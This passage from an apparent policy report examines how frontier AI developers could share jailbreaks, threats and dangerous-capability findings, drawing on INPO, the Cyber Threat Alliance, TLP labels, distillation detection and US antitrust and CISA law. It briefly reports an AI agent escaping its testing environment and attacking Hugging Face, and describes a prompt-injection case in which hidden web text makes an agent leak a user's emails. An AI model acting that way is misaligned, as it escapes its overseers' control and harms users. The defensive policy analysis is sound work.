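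Governments can provide seed money more quickly, as Japan's did for CISTEC, but they can also withdraw it. The US federal government stopped funding the ISAC for state and local governments in 2025, and the center turned to membership fees. This switch was hard because its members were public bodies with tight budgets. A founder who accepts a grant should know from the start which customers or members will fund the organization when the grant ends.

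Philanthropists can share the cost of some projects. Four joined the FMF's founding firms in supporting the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million research grant programme. Donors generally like to fund research with a visible result, and they may be less willing to pay for staff to answer urgent messages at night for several of the world's richest companies.

### Why firms hold back

A firm can pay its membership fee and still withhold what it knows. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) uses an economic model to explain why. Firms that share information can each reach a given level of security for less money, so all of them can gain. But each would gain more by using the others' information and sharing none of its own. Unless something discourages this, the firms stop sharing and the gains disappear.

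In the model, firms that share information also spend less on their own security, since they can rely partly on what others have found. Whether they end up safer depends on whether the shared information makes up for the lower spending.

*The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) models two firms that compete for customers. In the model, more sharing encourages more security spending, and vice versa. Sharing is also more valuable when customers regard the two firms' products as close substitutes. This is encouraging for frontier AI, whose developers sell similar services to the same customers, because it suggests that even fierce competitors may cooperate on security. But both papers are theoretical, and they reach different conclusions about whether sharing leads firms to spend less. A founder could ask members to report their security spending in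 confidence to see which conclusion is closer to the truth.

For example, suppose six developers have each found a different weakness that affects all their models. A developer that reports its weakness loses 3 units in staff time, embarrassment and the risk of a leak, and each of the other five gains 1. The others gain 5 in total, so each report leaves the group better off by 2.

If all six report, each developer receives 5 and loses 3, for a net gain of 2. But a developer that stays silent while the others report receives 5 and loses nothing. Whatever the others do, it is 3 better off staying silent. If all six follow this reasoning, nobody reports and everyone gets 0.

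The body could instead send reports only to developers that have submitted a report themselves. The table shows a single developer's gain or loss under each rule.

| Other developers that report | It reports | It keeps quiet and still receives reports | It keeps quiet and is excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 5 | 0 |

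Excluding developers that keep quiet changes what a developer does when the other five report. It now gets 2 by reporting and 0 by keeping quiet, so it reports. The same is true of all six, so sharing is stable.

A situation in which nobody reports is also stable. The first developer to report loses 3 and receives nothing, so exclusion gives it no reason to start. It breaks even if three others report and gains only if at least four do. The founders therefore need a way to start together, such as an agreement that takes effect only after five firms have signed. The FMF had all its members sign its agreement, so it did not have to ask one of them to go first. But the arrangement is voluntary, so signing does not oblige a firm to share anything.

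In this example, a small group is also fragile. If one of the six developers leaves, each remaining developer's gain falls from 2 to 1. If a second leaves, the other four only break even, and if a third leaves, the rest would be better off stopping. A founder could make the group sturdier by reducing the burden of sending a report, for instance by removing the sender's name or settling legal questions beforehand. With a burden of 1 instead of 3, even three developers would each come out ahead.

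The same test applies to admitting a new member. A seventh developer that reports something equally useful adds 1 to everyone's gain. If admitting it also makes leaks more likely, so that a member loses 2 more from each report it makes, the original members are worse off. The same firm might still be a good member of an outer group that receives only sanitised warnings.

Real developers deal with one another for years, which gives them another reason to share. A firm that withholds information may find its rivals less forthcoming later, even without a formal rule. Exclusion is also harder than the example suggests, because the body has to know that a silent firm had something to report and hadn't simply found nothing. It also harms the excluded developer's customers, who go on using a model with a known weakness. For an urgent danger, the body should probably warn everyone and withhold something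 else from the firm that failed to contribute, such as detailed analysis or a vote.

### Counting contributions or inspecting members

The Cyber Threat Alliance, a non-profit through which cybersecurity companies exchange data on attacks, uses a version of the exclusion rule. Besides paying a membership fee, members must submit a minimum amount of threat data to keep receiving what the others send. A scoring system gives more credit to data that comes with context, such as how an attacker used a particular file.

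A weekly minimum suits an industry in which every firm collects new malicious files all day. It can still encourage members to send whatever is plentiful, and scoring submissions for context only partly corrects that. Frontier developers would find it harder to meet a quota honestly. A developer might discover three serious jailbreaks in a week and then nothing worth reporting for two months, and a weekly minimum would lead it to submit trivia in the meantime.

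A better rule might list the kinds of discovery that members must report and set a deadline for each. Members with nothing to report would confirm this in writing every quarter. A false statement would clearly breach the agreement, whereas silence is ambiguous. Someone would still have to find out that the statement was false.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) deals with this by inspecting its members' plants. American power companies founded it in 1979, months after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and every operator of a commercial reactor in the country belongs to it. Roughly every two years, a team that includes experienced staff from other companies visits each plant, observes the work, interviews employees and gives the plant a rating.

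INPO keeps the report confidential, which makes it easier for employees to be frank. It takes the results to the company's chief executive, and the industry's chief executives learn at their meetings how one another's plants did. A chief executive may find it harder to ignore competitors who think his plant endangers theirs than to ignore a letter from an association. After Three Mile Island, the companies believed that one more serious accident anywhere could close every reactor in the country. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees 1994), the standard study of INPO, takes its title from this fear.

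Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the nuclear companies' mutual insurer, requires its members to belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) and takes INPO's ratings into account when it sets premiums. A poor evaluation can therefore raise a company's premiums as well as embarrass its chief executive.

American reactors went from producing less than 60 per cent of their potential output in 1980 to about 90 per cent by the early 2000s, and emergency shutdowns became much rarer. Rees gives INPO a good deal of the credit. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and both the regulator and INPO oversaw every plant, so there is no group of plants without that oversight to compare them with. Some of the later improvement came after electricity markets opened to competition and a few companies bought up many of the reactors, changes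 that raised plants' output by about 10 per cent according to *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2012).

Individual cases suggest that INPO needs the backing of a regulator. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, INPO criticised the management for years with little result. In 1987 the regulator shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's board a severe report on its executives, and the company's two most senior leaders soon left. INPO's criticism had much more effect once the plant was losing money every day.

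Inspections also miss serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. The damage had developed over several years, and neither INPO's inspectors nor the regulator's had caught it.

The visits worked partly because most power companies in 1979 had a local monopoly, so an engineer who inspected another company's plant could not use what he saw to win its customers. Frontier AI developers could copy the visits, but they compete with each other, and an engineer who spent two weeks inside a rival would learn a lot of commercially valuable information. Independent inspectors would reduce this problem, though they would know less about how such a company works from day to day.

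AI developers also have less reason to fear a competitor's failure than power companies did. A disaster at one developer might bring strict new rules for all of them, but a smaller failure would send its customers to its rivals, so the incentive to help a struggling competitor is less reliable. An insurer could change this if developers needed insurance to operate.

An organisation that inspects its members, rates them and raises their costs when they do badly is close to being a self-regulator. A founder may want that power, but firms will be more careful about what they tell an organisation that has it. A new body for frontier AI seems better off starting with required reports and deadlines. It can add inspections later if false statements prove common.

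### Whether the funders control the body

When four AI companies announced the FMF in 2023, some observers suspected it was a lobby group. Mark Fagan, who teaches public policy at Harvard, told Fortune (2023) that any organisation trying to influence policymaking can count as a lobbyist. He expected lawmakers to treat the FMF with caution but also use its expertise.

The FMF denies that it lobbies, which seems to be true in the legal sense. In its first tax return it ticked the box for organisations that spent no more than 2,000 dollars on in-house lobbying. Federal disclosure law also does not count congressional testimony or written comments in public proceedings as lobbying, and these are how the FMF usually addresses the government. Fagan's definition is broader, and more useful for judging the organisation's independence. At the June 2026 hearing, Meserole said he would not advocate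 specific policies. He then advised policymakers to strengthen existing channels for sharing information instead of creating new ones, and asked for clearer guidance on antitrust and export control law. This may be good advice, but it would also protect the FMF from a competitor and its members from lawsuits.

A captured organisation can serve its funders without lobbying, by working hard on threats that cost them money and slowly on those that embarrass them. American officials estimate that adversarial distillation costs developers billions of dollars a year in profit, one person familiar with the findings told Hindustan Times. But there is also a security reason to stop it, since a copied model may lack the original's safeguards, so the Frontier Model Forum's (FMF) work on distillation doesn't prove capture. Comparing how promptly members report attacks by outsiders and failures of their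 own would give better evidence, but nobody outside the FMF can make that comparison.

Adding independent directors is the usual answer to this charge. The FMF's first tax return lists four of its five directors as independent, but on this form the word mainly means that the organisation does not pay the director or do substantial business with them or their family. The four appear to be the founding firms' appointees. A director independent in the ordinary sense would work for someone other than a member firm, serve a fixed term and not need the members' approval to stay.

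At its launch, the FMF planned to consult outsiders more formally by setting up an advisory board within months, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our purpose*. In September 2024 it still promised a board on its *Our mission* page, with members from academia and civil society. By September 2026 it had removed the promise from the page, and its list of news contained no announcement of such a board. Advisers cannot outvote the members, but they can ask difficult questions and resign publicly.

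Published rules are a safeguard that is easier to put in place. In its first year, the FMF had a conflict-of-interest policy but no whistleblower policy and no independent audit of its accounts. It had only just begun to hire, and it may have filled these gaps since. It has also invited comments on its jailbreak rating scheme until 21 December 2026. It will review them with its members, so outsiders can influence the scheme but the members keep the final decision.

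Open admission criteria address a different worry, that established firms will use the body to shut out a competitor. The FMF publishes its criteria, and the capability test is fairly generous, but a rival could be treated unfairly when its safety record is judged. Publishing the reasons for each refusal, with the applicant's consent, would make unfair treatment harder to carry out and easier to spot.

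None of these safeguards would guarantee independence, but INPO's history suggests that a body can be useful without it. INPO's directors come from the companies it inspects, but those companies had a strong common interest in safety, and a regulator could close their plants if INPO failed. The board's composition matters more where that threat is weak, as it still is for frontier AI.

If a founder can win only one concession from the funders, it should probably be a whistleblower policy that lets staff take a serious concern outside the organisation. Staff may be the only people outside a member firm who know that it is hiding something dangerous, and that firm pays a sixth of their salaries.

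## Deciding what to share and how to handle it

### The Frontier Model Forum's three categories

A rule requiring members to report certain discoveries needs a list of those discoveries. The nearest thing frontier AI has to such a list is the agreement that the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) announced on 28 March 2025. The FMF spent about a year settling the agreement's scope and legal protections with experts and lawyers from the member firms. The agreement covers three kinds of information.

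Vulnerabilities are flaws that let someone get past a model's safeguards or interfere with how it should work. For example, a homework assistant that should give only hints might give the whole answer when a pupil asks for it as a song. Threats are attempts to reach or manipulate a model without permission, such as hundreds of failed logins to a developer's servers from one address. A report of a threat may include who seems to be responsible. Capabilities of concern are things a model can do that could cause large-scale harm. A developer might report, without sharing the solutions, that its new model solves practice hacking puzzles that every earlier model failed.

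Members are probably slowest to share information about capabilities of concern. A vulnerability report may embarrass the sender, but a capability report shows competitors how good an unreleased model is. The law is also less settled here. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* says that existing US antitrust guidance on cyber threats may not cover discussions of capabilities or release dates.

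The breakouts of 2026 fit the categories badly. When an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, the agent was the source of the threat, whereas the FMF defines threats as things people do to models. Members could file the event under model autonomy, which the FMF gives as an example of a capability of concern. They would then be likely to report what the agent can do, but other developers most need to know how it got out. A new body would do well to add a category for failures of control, in which a developer's own system does something its staff have not authorised.

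The agreement also limits how recipients may use an item. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses, including detecting threats, testing models, repairing safeguards, planning for incidents and safety research. Another of the nine is generating training data to close a known safety gap, though it would be hard to rule out every commercial benefit from this. A developer that trains its filter on a rival's collection of jailbreaks may find that it also blocks fewer honest customers, which helps sales. The list is more useful against plain abuse, such as giving a competitor's report to the sales team.

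### What members exchanged in the first year

Before the agreement, the Frontier Model Forum had experimented with sharing material that its members were publishing anyway. It helped to notify researchers at other firms about jailbreaks that Anthropic had written up and about OpenAI's reports on misuse. This is a sensible way for any new body to practise, because a leak would do almost no harm.

In its update of 16 February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. A collection is more useful than the same jailbreaks sent one at a time, because an engineer can use it to check whether a fix for one jailbreak also stops similar ones. The Forum had also used the shared information to write guidance and build test datasets for dual-use prompts, questions that either an attacker or a legitimate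 researcher might ask a model.

The Frontier Model Forum added in May that the shared information had "led to concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but it gave no example. It has not disclosed how many items members sent, how soon after discovery they sent them, or how often a recipient changed anything as a result. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that assesses AI developers on safety, called the details of how the agreement was implemented and used "unclear", and the February update clarified little.

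The FMF has good reason to hide the contents of the reports, but publishing totals would not help attackers. It could announce, for example, that members had sent 40 items and that 25 of them led to a change. A total for all six firms would also reveal little about any one of them.

Outsiders know equally little about the planned pilot with non-members. In May the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) said it was still working on it. As of September 2026, the FMF's publications page listed no later update on information sharing, though the pilot may have started without an announcement. Whoever runs it will have to decide what a newcomer receives first. The FMF's own history suggests starting with items that would do little damage in the wrong hands, then moving on to working jailbreaks once the newcomer has sent some useful reports.

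### From the finder to the engineer

The FMF has protocols for handling these items but has not published them. Cybersecurity bodies have a well-known routine that needs only modest changes for AI models. The homework assistant's song trick can serve as an example, assuming it also works on models that could reveal more dangerous information.

The developer that finds the trick starts by removing the pupil's name, account and conversation from its report and writing a new example that triggers the same failure. Trade secrets need more care. Toner (2026), who leads a research center at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board, points out in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that a firm's secrets about designing and training models often amount to a few sentences, perhaps only one. An engineer who explains why the filter missed the song may give away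 how the filter works. The report should describe what the model did and leave out the cause, unless recipients need it to repair their own models.

Next, the sender labels the report to show how far recipients may pass it on. Most cybersecurity bodies use the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), as does the US cybersecurity agency CISA in its 2025 playbook for AI incidents. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, maintains the current version, which dates from 2022.

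| Label | Who may see the item | Possible use in a body for frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who receive it | The exact wording of a jailbreak that still works |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need it | A description of the weakness, for the engineers repairing it |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, and clients who need it to protect themselves | Signs of an attack that business customers should look for |
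| TLP:GREEN | The wider professional community, but not the public | A general warning to smaller developers and researchers |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | Advice that the body publishes after the repair |

One report can carry several labels. The song's exact wording might be red while the sentence "check how your model handles requests for verse" is green, so that recipients can share the warning more widely than the trick.

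A TLP label has no legal force of its own. It works because members have promised to respect it, and their agreement has to set out the consequences of breaking that promise. The label only limits who can see an item, so a body also needs rules on how members can use it, such as the FMF's list of permitted uses. Without them, a firm could keep a red item secret and still exploit it. None of the FMF's updates on its agreement mentions TLP, so its members may use labels of their own.

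The report then goes to the body's staff, who check that the trick works, that nobody has already reported it, that it falls within the agreement and that the sender has not left a customer's name in the report. Checking that the trick works requires people who can test models, and an organisation with only lawyers and policy staff would have to forward reports without testing them. If the sender wants to stay anonymous, the staff also remove anything that would identify the sender.

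A named engineer at each firm that receives the report acknowledges it, ideally within a day, and tries the song on the firm's own models. The engineer then tells the body whether the models were affected and, later, whether the firm has repaired them. Firms tend to skip this reply because it helps only others. But without it, the staff cannot tell a firm that has fixed the problem from one that never opened the message, and the sender never learns whether the report was worth sending.

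Finally, someone has to review old items. Once every member has repaired its models, the sender can agree to lower the label from red to green or clear. A jailbreak that also works on an open-weight model should stay red for much longer, because it will still work for anyone who has downloaded that model. Network addresses become outdated within weeks, and the body should delete them before they are reassigned to innocent customers. If a recipient has used an item to train a model, as the FMF's permitted uses allow, deleting the item does not remove what the model learned from it.

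### Hiding a sender among six firms

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* treats the anonymity of reporters as a choice for the designer of a reporting system. A body with six members leaves little of that choice. A firm that receives a report can rule itself out, so a blind guess at the sender would be right one time in five, compared with one time in 299 in a body of 300 members.

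The contents of a report usually narrow down further who could have sent it. A report about a cloud customer running a stolen model almost certainly comes from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and if Google is reading it, only two of those remain. The example conversation may show the habits of a particular model. Two recipients who discuss the report can also rule each other out.

The body's staff can help conceal which firm reported a failure by reproducing it on a different model and sending out that version under the body's own name. They can also hold a report for a few days so that nobody connects it with a competitor's sudden outage, though this is a bad idea for urgent reports.

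In such a small group, it is probably better to name the sender. Engineers can then save time by calling each other with questions. The agreement would have to forbid members from using a report in advertising or litigation against the sender, though the FMF's permitted uses already appear to rule out advertising. The group would still need to keep the sender's name from outsiders, including journalists, officials and the larger circle of firms that receive only sanitised warnings.

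### A copying campaign from detection to action

Adversarial distillation is the best-documented subject on which FMF members have shared their observations. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI confirmed in April 2026 that it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the FMF declined to comment.

Copiers especially value replies that show the stronger model's reasoning. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), copiers ask a model to show its reasoning, to criticise a chain of reasoning they supply, or to grade an answer and explain the mark. A mathematics teacher might do all three, and the FMF acknowledges that each method has innocent uses.

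In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese firms, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its models. Toner told the Senate that Anthropic attributed over 16 million exchanges to them, across more than 24,000 accounts. This averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which would be unremarkable for a business customer, so investigators have to look for what the accounts have in common.

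Nobody has published any of the alerts that FMF members exchange about this, but the process might go as follows. A developer notices 300 accounts that registered in the same week, pay with the same few cards and send almost identical science questions. It removes its customers' names and the details of its detection system, keeps the network addresses and a general description of the questions, and labels the report TLP:AMBER+STRICT. The body's staff check that the addresses do not belong to a university or another service shared by thousands of innocent people.

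A second developer searches its own records and finds 200 similar accounts, most of which appeared the day after the first developer began blocking its 300. It has someone review them, closes those that break its terms of service and reports back. A third developer finds nothing and reports that too. The first developer now knows that its block mostly moved the copying elsewhere, which it could not have learned from its own records. After a few weeks the staff delete the addresses.

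Pooling can also help developers avoid punishing the wrong customers. Suppose two developers have the same million customers, of whom 1,000 are copiers. A suspicious pattern of questions appears in 90 per cent of copiers' accounts and in 1 per cent of honest ones. The table shows which customers the developers would catch.

| Where the pattern appears | Copiers | Honest customers | Share who are copiers |
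|---|---|---|---|
| At one developer | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| At both, if honest customers show it at each by chance | 810 | 100 | 89% |
| At both, if half the honest customers who show it at one also show it at the other | 810 | 4,995 | 14% |

A developer that acted alone would close eleven honest accounts for every copier's. If two developers compared records, and honest customers behaved independently at each, about nine in ten of the customers who looked suspicious to both would be copiers. But many honest customers don't behave independently. For example, a company whose business is comparing AI models sends the same questions to all of them. If half of the honest suspects behave like this, comparing records barely helps. The more valuable signals are those that honest customers rarely produce anywhere, such as one payment card used under dozens of different names.

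Wrongly flagging activity harms honest customers. Toner warns that many measures against distillation would probably flag legitimate activity too, and notes that academics commonly distil models for research without anyone objecting.

Even full cooperation would not reveal all copying. Foreign developers also buy records of conversations that other people held through legitimate accounts, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. These sales happen outside the US companies' systems, so the companies could not detect them even by pooling all their records. The FMF's exchange was also narrower in April than its members wanted because they were unsure how much antitrust law allowed them to share.

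### Security or revenue

Meserole, the FMF's director, gave Congress two security reasons to stop adversarial distillation. A foreign rival could use it to improve its own models faster, and hackers linked to its government could then use those models to attack the United States. If the rival releases a copied model openly, criminals anywhere can use it without the original's safeguards. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, published a similar argument that the US government has its own interest in keeping these capabilities from the Chinese military, regardless of how much the firms lose in sales.

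These arguments depend on how much distillation contributes to Chinese progress. Toner finds this unclear from public information and thinks several other factors, including the skill of Chinese researchers, matter at least as much. The three American developers had not shown by April how much of China's progress relied on distillation, according to Hindustan Times. If Chinese firms would build equally capable models a few months later without distillation, stopping it would provide a few months of security. Stopping it would protect American developers' prices for as long as the restrictions worked.

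Meserole went further and told Congress that any effort to secure critical infrastructure would be "ineffective" without a parallel effort against distillation. That seems too strong, because a water company that repairs its software is safer from attackers whichever model they use.

Sharing protects both security and revenue, in proportions that vary between reports. A campaign to collect answers about finding software flaws is a security matter, while one that copies the tone of a customer service assistant is a commercial dispute that the developer can take to court. General reasoning is harder to classify because it improves a model at almost everything, and the FMF counts it among the capabilities that copiers seek. Members could ask whether they would send the same alert if the copier were an American start-up with good safeguards. If they would, the alert is probably about revenue.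 The distinction matters because the agreement allows members to use shared threat information only for safety and security.

The body also has to weigh work on distillation against other uses of its staff's time. Stealing the file of trained parameters gives a thief the whole model, which distillation cannot do. Toner fears that focusing too narrowly on distillation would draw attention away from such threats. She still favours sharing threat intelligence, because the same channels help developers catch other kinds of misuse. *AI Distillation Attacks*, published by IAPS, a think tank that wants the government to step in, describes the industry's own defences as necessary but insufficient.

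### Findings too dangerous to circulate

A few engineers can deal with most jailbreaks and then forget them. But some findings stay dangerous for years and interest many legitimate researchers, so the body can't publish them or simply delete them. Biologists have tried another way to handle such findings.

Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether an order resembles a known toxin or pathogen. In October 2025 the journal *Science* published *Strengthening Nucleic Acid Biosecurity Screening Against Generative Protein Design Tools*, a Microsoft-led study by Wittmann and colleagues. The researchers used AI tools to redesign harmful proteins on a computer, without making any, and found that the screening software could not reliably recognise the new versions. They told the software's makers and worked with them on repairs for months before publishing. The updated software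 caught, on average, about 97 per cent of the versions that the researchers thought most likely to work.

The published paper describes the problem and the repair, but its authors gave the sensitive data and code to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva, which sorts the material into tiers by how dangerous it is. Researchers who want access must state who they are, where they work and how they intend to use the material. Experts review each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality. The arrangement allows IBBIS to release material once it is no longer dangerous and provides for a successor if IBBIS closes.

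IBBIS grew out of a project at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American charity, and began work in 2024. It depends mainly on philanthropic grants. Microsoft, whose researchers led the study, gave it an endowment to pay for storing this material and reviewing requests. An endowment gives a donor less influence than an annual fee, because the donor cannot threaten to withhold next year's payment. IBBIS has other ties to the subject, since it develops free screening software and one of its employees co-wrote the study.

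Tiered access prevents other researchers from fully checking the results unless IBBIS lets them in. That seems an acceptable drawback for this study. It would be harder to accept if a developer used the same arrangement to hide evidence that its own product was unsafe, so a custodian should insist on telling the public that a problem exists, even when the details stay restricted.

The FMF could use tiers of access for tools it hopes to circulate but considers too sensitive to publish. A summary of a test dataset might go to any serious developer, scores on it to outside evaluators, and the questions themselves to named engineers who need to run the test. A committee can safely take two weeks to consider such a request, but urgent alerts, such as a warning about a jailbreak already in use, need a separate, faster route. The FMF would also be awkwardly placed to control access to findings about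 its own members, because they pay its staff and would be among those requesting access.

### Signs that the exchange is failing

The most obvious failure is sharing too many trivial alerts. Engineers who receive thirty of them a week stop reading and miss an important one. Meserole told Congress that channels for frontier AI should put useful information ahead of volume, but senders need a common way to judge what is useful. When Anthropic proposed its own scale for jailbreaks in July 2026, it complained that nobody had an agreed way to describe their severity.

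The FMF has tried to supply one for cyberattacks with its draft scale. Ferreira explains that the scale gives a jailbreak zero to three points on each of four questions: how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. The first question matters most. A jailbreak that helps someone knock a website offline scores zero on it, because attackers can already buy that service cheaply. The body could send such a case in a weekly summary and reserve urgent alerts for high scores. The FMF advises against relying on the scale until it has finished the consultation.

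Late notices are a worse sign than trivial ones. If members keep finding a problem in their own records or in the newspapers before the alert arrives, the review takes too long. But a fast alert doesn't help if the sender has removed all the useful details. For example, a warning that "a sophisticated actor is extracting model capabilities" gives an engineer nothing to search for. When several recipients reply with the same question, the sender has probably removed the answer, and the body can ask for it and correct the instructions for next time.

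Leaks can end the exchange. Toner cites two breaches. In 2023, an intruder entered OpenAI's internal communication channels and took information about how the company develops its technology. In the spring of 2026, hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to several leading developers. As with Mercor, one successful attack on an intermediary body would expose several developers, and a library of their unrepaired weaknesses would be a very attractive target. The staff can put a small, harmless variation in each firm's copy of a red item, so that if the text appears online they can tell whose copy leaked. They should also worry if members' reports gradually become vaguer, since firms may suspect a leak long before anyone can prove it.

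In the last failure, the recipient gets the report on time and acknowledges it, but the label prevents them from showing it to whoever runs the filter. This is easy to miss because every step appears to have worked. It could happen if a red item goes to a policy manager, or if a contractor maintains the system and the label allows only employees to see the report. A cloud provider might also learn of an attack on its customers under a label that forbids it to warn them.

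Outside researchers already face a similar problem. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that developers often provide no clear way to get a jailbreak to the right team, and that its authors have had to go through people they knew at the firms. A body can avoid this by keeping an up-to-date list of the engineers responsible for each kind of problem, and by letting a recipient ask the sender for a label that allows wider sharing and get an answer the same day. After each serious alert, the staff should find out who repaired the model and whether that person saw the report.

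## Making the exchange lawful

### Why antitrust lawyers worry

Even a carefully labelled report can expose its sender to legal risk, because the firms that need it are the sender's competitors. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices or limiting output, without weighing their possible benefits. They usually judge an exchange of information by its likely effects, which depend on what the firms share, how old it is and how few firms dominate the market.

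Six developers selling similar services to the same customers can expect close antitrust scrutiny. If one of them mentions on a call that it will hold back its next model until March, the others learn that they can delay their own models without losing customers. If they all do so, a court may infer that they agreed to delay. Private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses, and each defendant can be liable for the whole sum.

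A good motive gives competitors only limited protection under antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a National Society of Professional Engineers rule that barred members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. An antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks the case may also prevent agencies from accepting safety as a justification for weaker competition in AI. This is a serious problem for developers who want to slow down together, but a much smaller one for a developer reporting a jailbreak, because helping a competitor repair its filter doesn't weaken competition.

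### What the agencies have put in writing

In April 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce federal antitrust law, said in a joint statement that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. According to Mondaq, they meant technical material such as threat indicators and defensive measures, not prices, output, customers, costs or strategic plans. An attacker's network address doesn't help a competitor decide what to charge, and neither do most jailbreaks, but findings about what a new model can do could help.

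In December 2024 the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their broader guidelines on collaboration between competitors without replacing them. In February 2026 they asked the public what new guidelines should cover, and mentioned information sharing as one possibility. Comments closed on 24 April. Winston & Strawn's *FTC And DOJ Request Public Comments* (2026) notes that the agencies did not say whether or when they would publish new guidelines.

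Several experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) wanted the agencies to restore protection for information exchanges. One asked for the return of a 1996 policy on health care that lawyers in other industries had relied on for decades. The policy protected surveys of prices and costs if a third party ran them, the data were more than three months old, and at least five firms contributed to each figure. An intermediary body could easily run such a survey, but threat information needs a separate rule because a warning about an attack is almost worthless after three months.

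Officials have been reluctant to judge AI developers' existing cooperation. In April 2026 a reporter asked Omeed Assefi, then the Justice Department's acting antitrust chief, about three developers' work together against adversarial distillation. He declined to assess it and said only that his division monitored the area, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

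### What the 2015 Act protects

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives firms stronger protection because courts have to apply it. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) sets out the main terms. Private firms may share information about cyber threats with each other and with the federal government. The Act exempts them from antitrust liability for doing so and shields them from other lawsuits over sharing that follows its rules. Information they give the government is exempt from public-records requests. In return, they must remove personal information before sharing.

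CNAS's *America's AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (2026) adds that regulators can't use the information in proceedings against the firm that shared it, and that the protection from lawsuits is strongest for material sent through designated Department of Homeland Security channels. According to Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, the Act also preserves attorney-client privilege and overrides state law. Price-fixing, boycotts, and exchanges of customer lists or plans for future competition remain illegal, even when done in the name of security.

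In early December 2026 the Act was in force, but Congress had extended it only to the 11th, in a stopgap funding bill. An earlier extension ran to the end of September. Before these extensions the Act had lapsed twice, for six weeks after it expired on 30 September 2025 and for three days from 31 January 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026).

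Lawyers may still dispute whether the Act protects information shared during its two lapses. Wiley Connect describes the February extension as retroactive to the original expiry date, but Bureaucracy Times, citing government guidance, treats both lapses as periods without protection. A firm that shared sensitive information in October 2025 should get legal advice before relying on the Act.

Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, is holding up a long extension over an issue that has little to do with information sharing. He wants the bill to stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). The House avoided his committee by putting an extension through 2035 into its annual defence bill. On 3 December the Senate's majority leader took the first procedural step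 towards a package that would fund the government and might include the defence bill, according to Richman's *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* (2026). The negotiators had not released a text, so nobody outside the talks could tell whether the package included the extension.

It is unclear how much a lapse harms sharing in practice. CNAS quotes a legislative staffer's forecast that the flow of threat information would fall by 80 to 90 per cent. Michael Daniel, who runs the Cyber Threat Alliance and co-wrote the CNAS article, told Roll Call in October that he had not seen much change. He was speaking mainly of a year of short extensions, and his members had contracts and habits that predated the uncertainty. But he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting to share, and anyone founding a body for frontier AI would be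 in that position. The founding agreement should specify what members may still exchange during a lapse. Material that clearly fits the 2014 statement is a sensible minimum.

### Whether AI findings fit the Act

The Act protects the sharing of "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures, which Congress defined with computer break-ins in mind. An indicator can describe a security vulnerability or a way of defeating a security control, which protects a computer system or its data from unauthorised interference.

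Some attacks on AI models fit the legal definitions well. If hidden text on a web page makes an AI agent send its user's emails to a stranger, the attacker has obtained private data without permission, and a report of the trick is an indicator in the ordinary sense. A jailbreak that gets a model to explain how to make a weapon is harder to classify, because nobody has broken into anything and the model has answered its own user. A lawyer could argue that the model's safeguards are a security control and that the jailbreak defeats them, but a firm that relied on this argument would risk becoming the test case.

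Most dangerous-capability findings fall outside the Act's definitions. A model's ability to help design a pathogen, for example, is neither an attack on a computer nor a flaw in one. But if a model discovers a hole in a common web browser, the Act allows firms to report the hole itself, because it is a vulnerability.

Adversarial distillation may fall outside the Act, because it is defined partly by a breach of terms of service and the Act excludes conduct that only breaches consumer terms. Copiers who open thousands of accounts under false names have arguably done more than that, and many would be using business accounts rather than consumer ones anyway. Daniel told Roll Call that he could make a good argument that the existing definitions cover much of what AI needs, but that Congress should add distillation.

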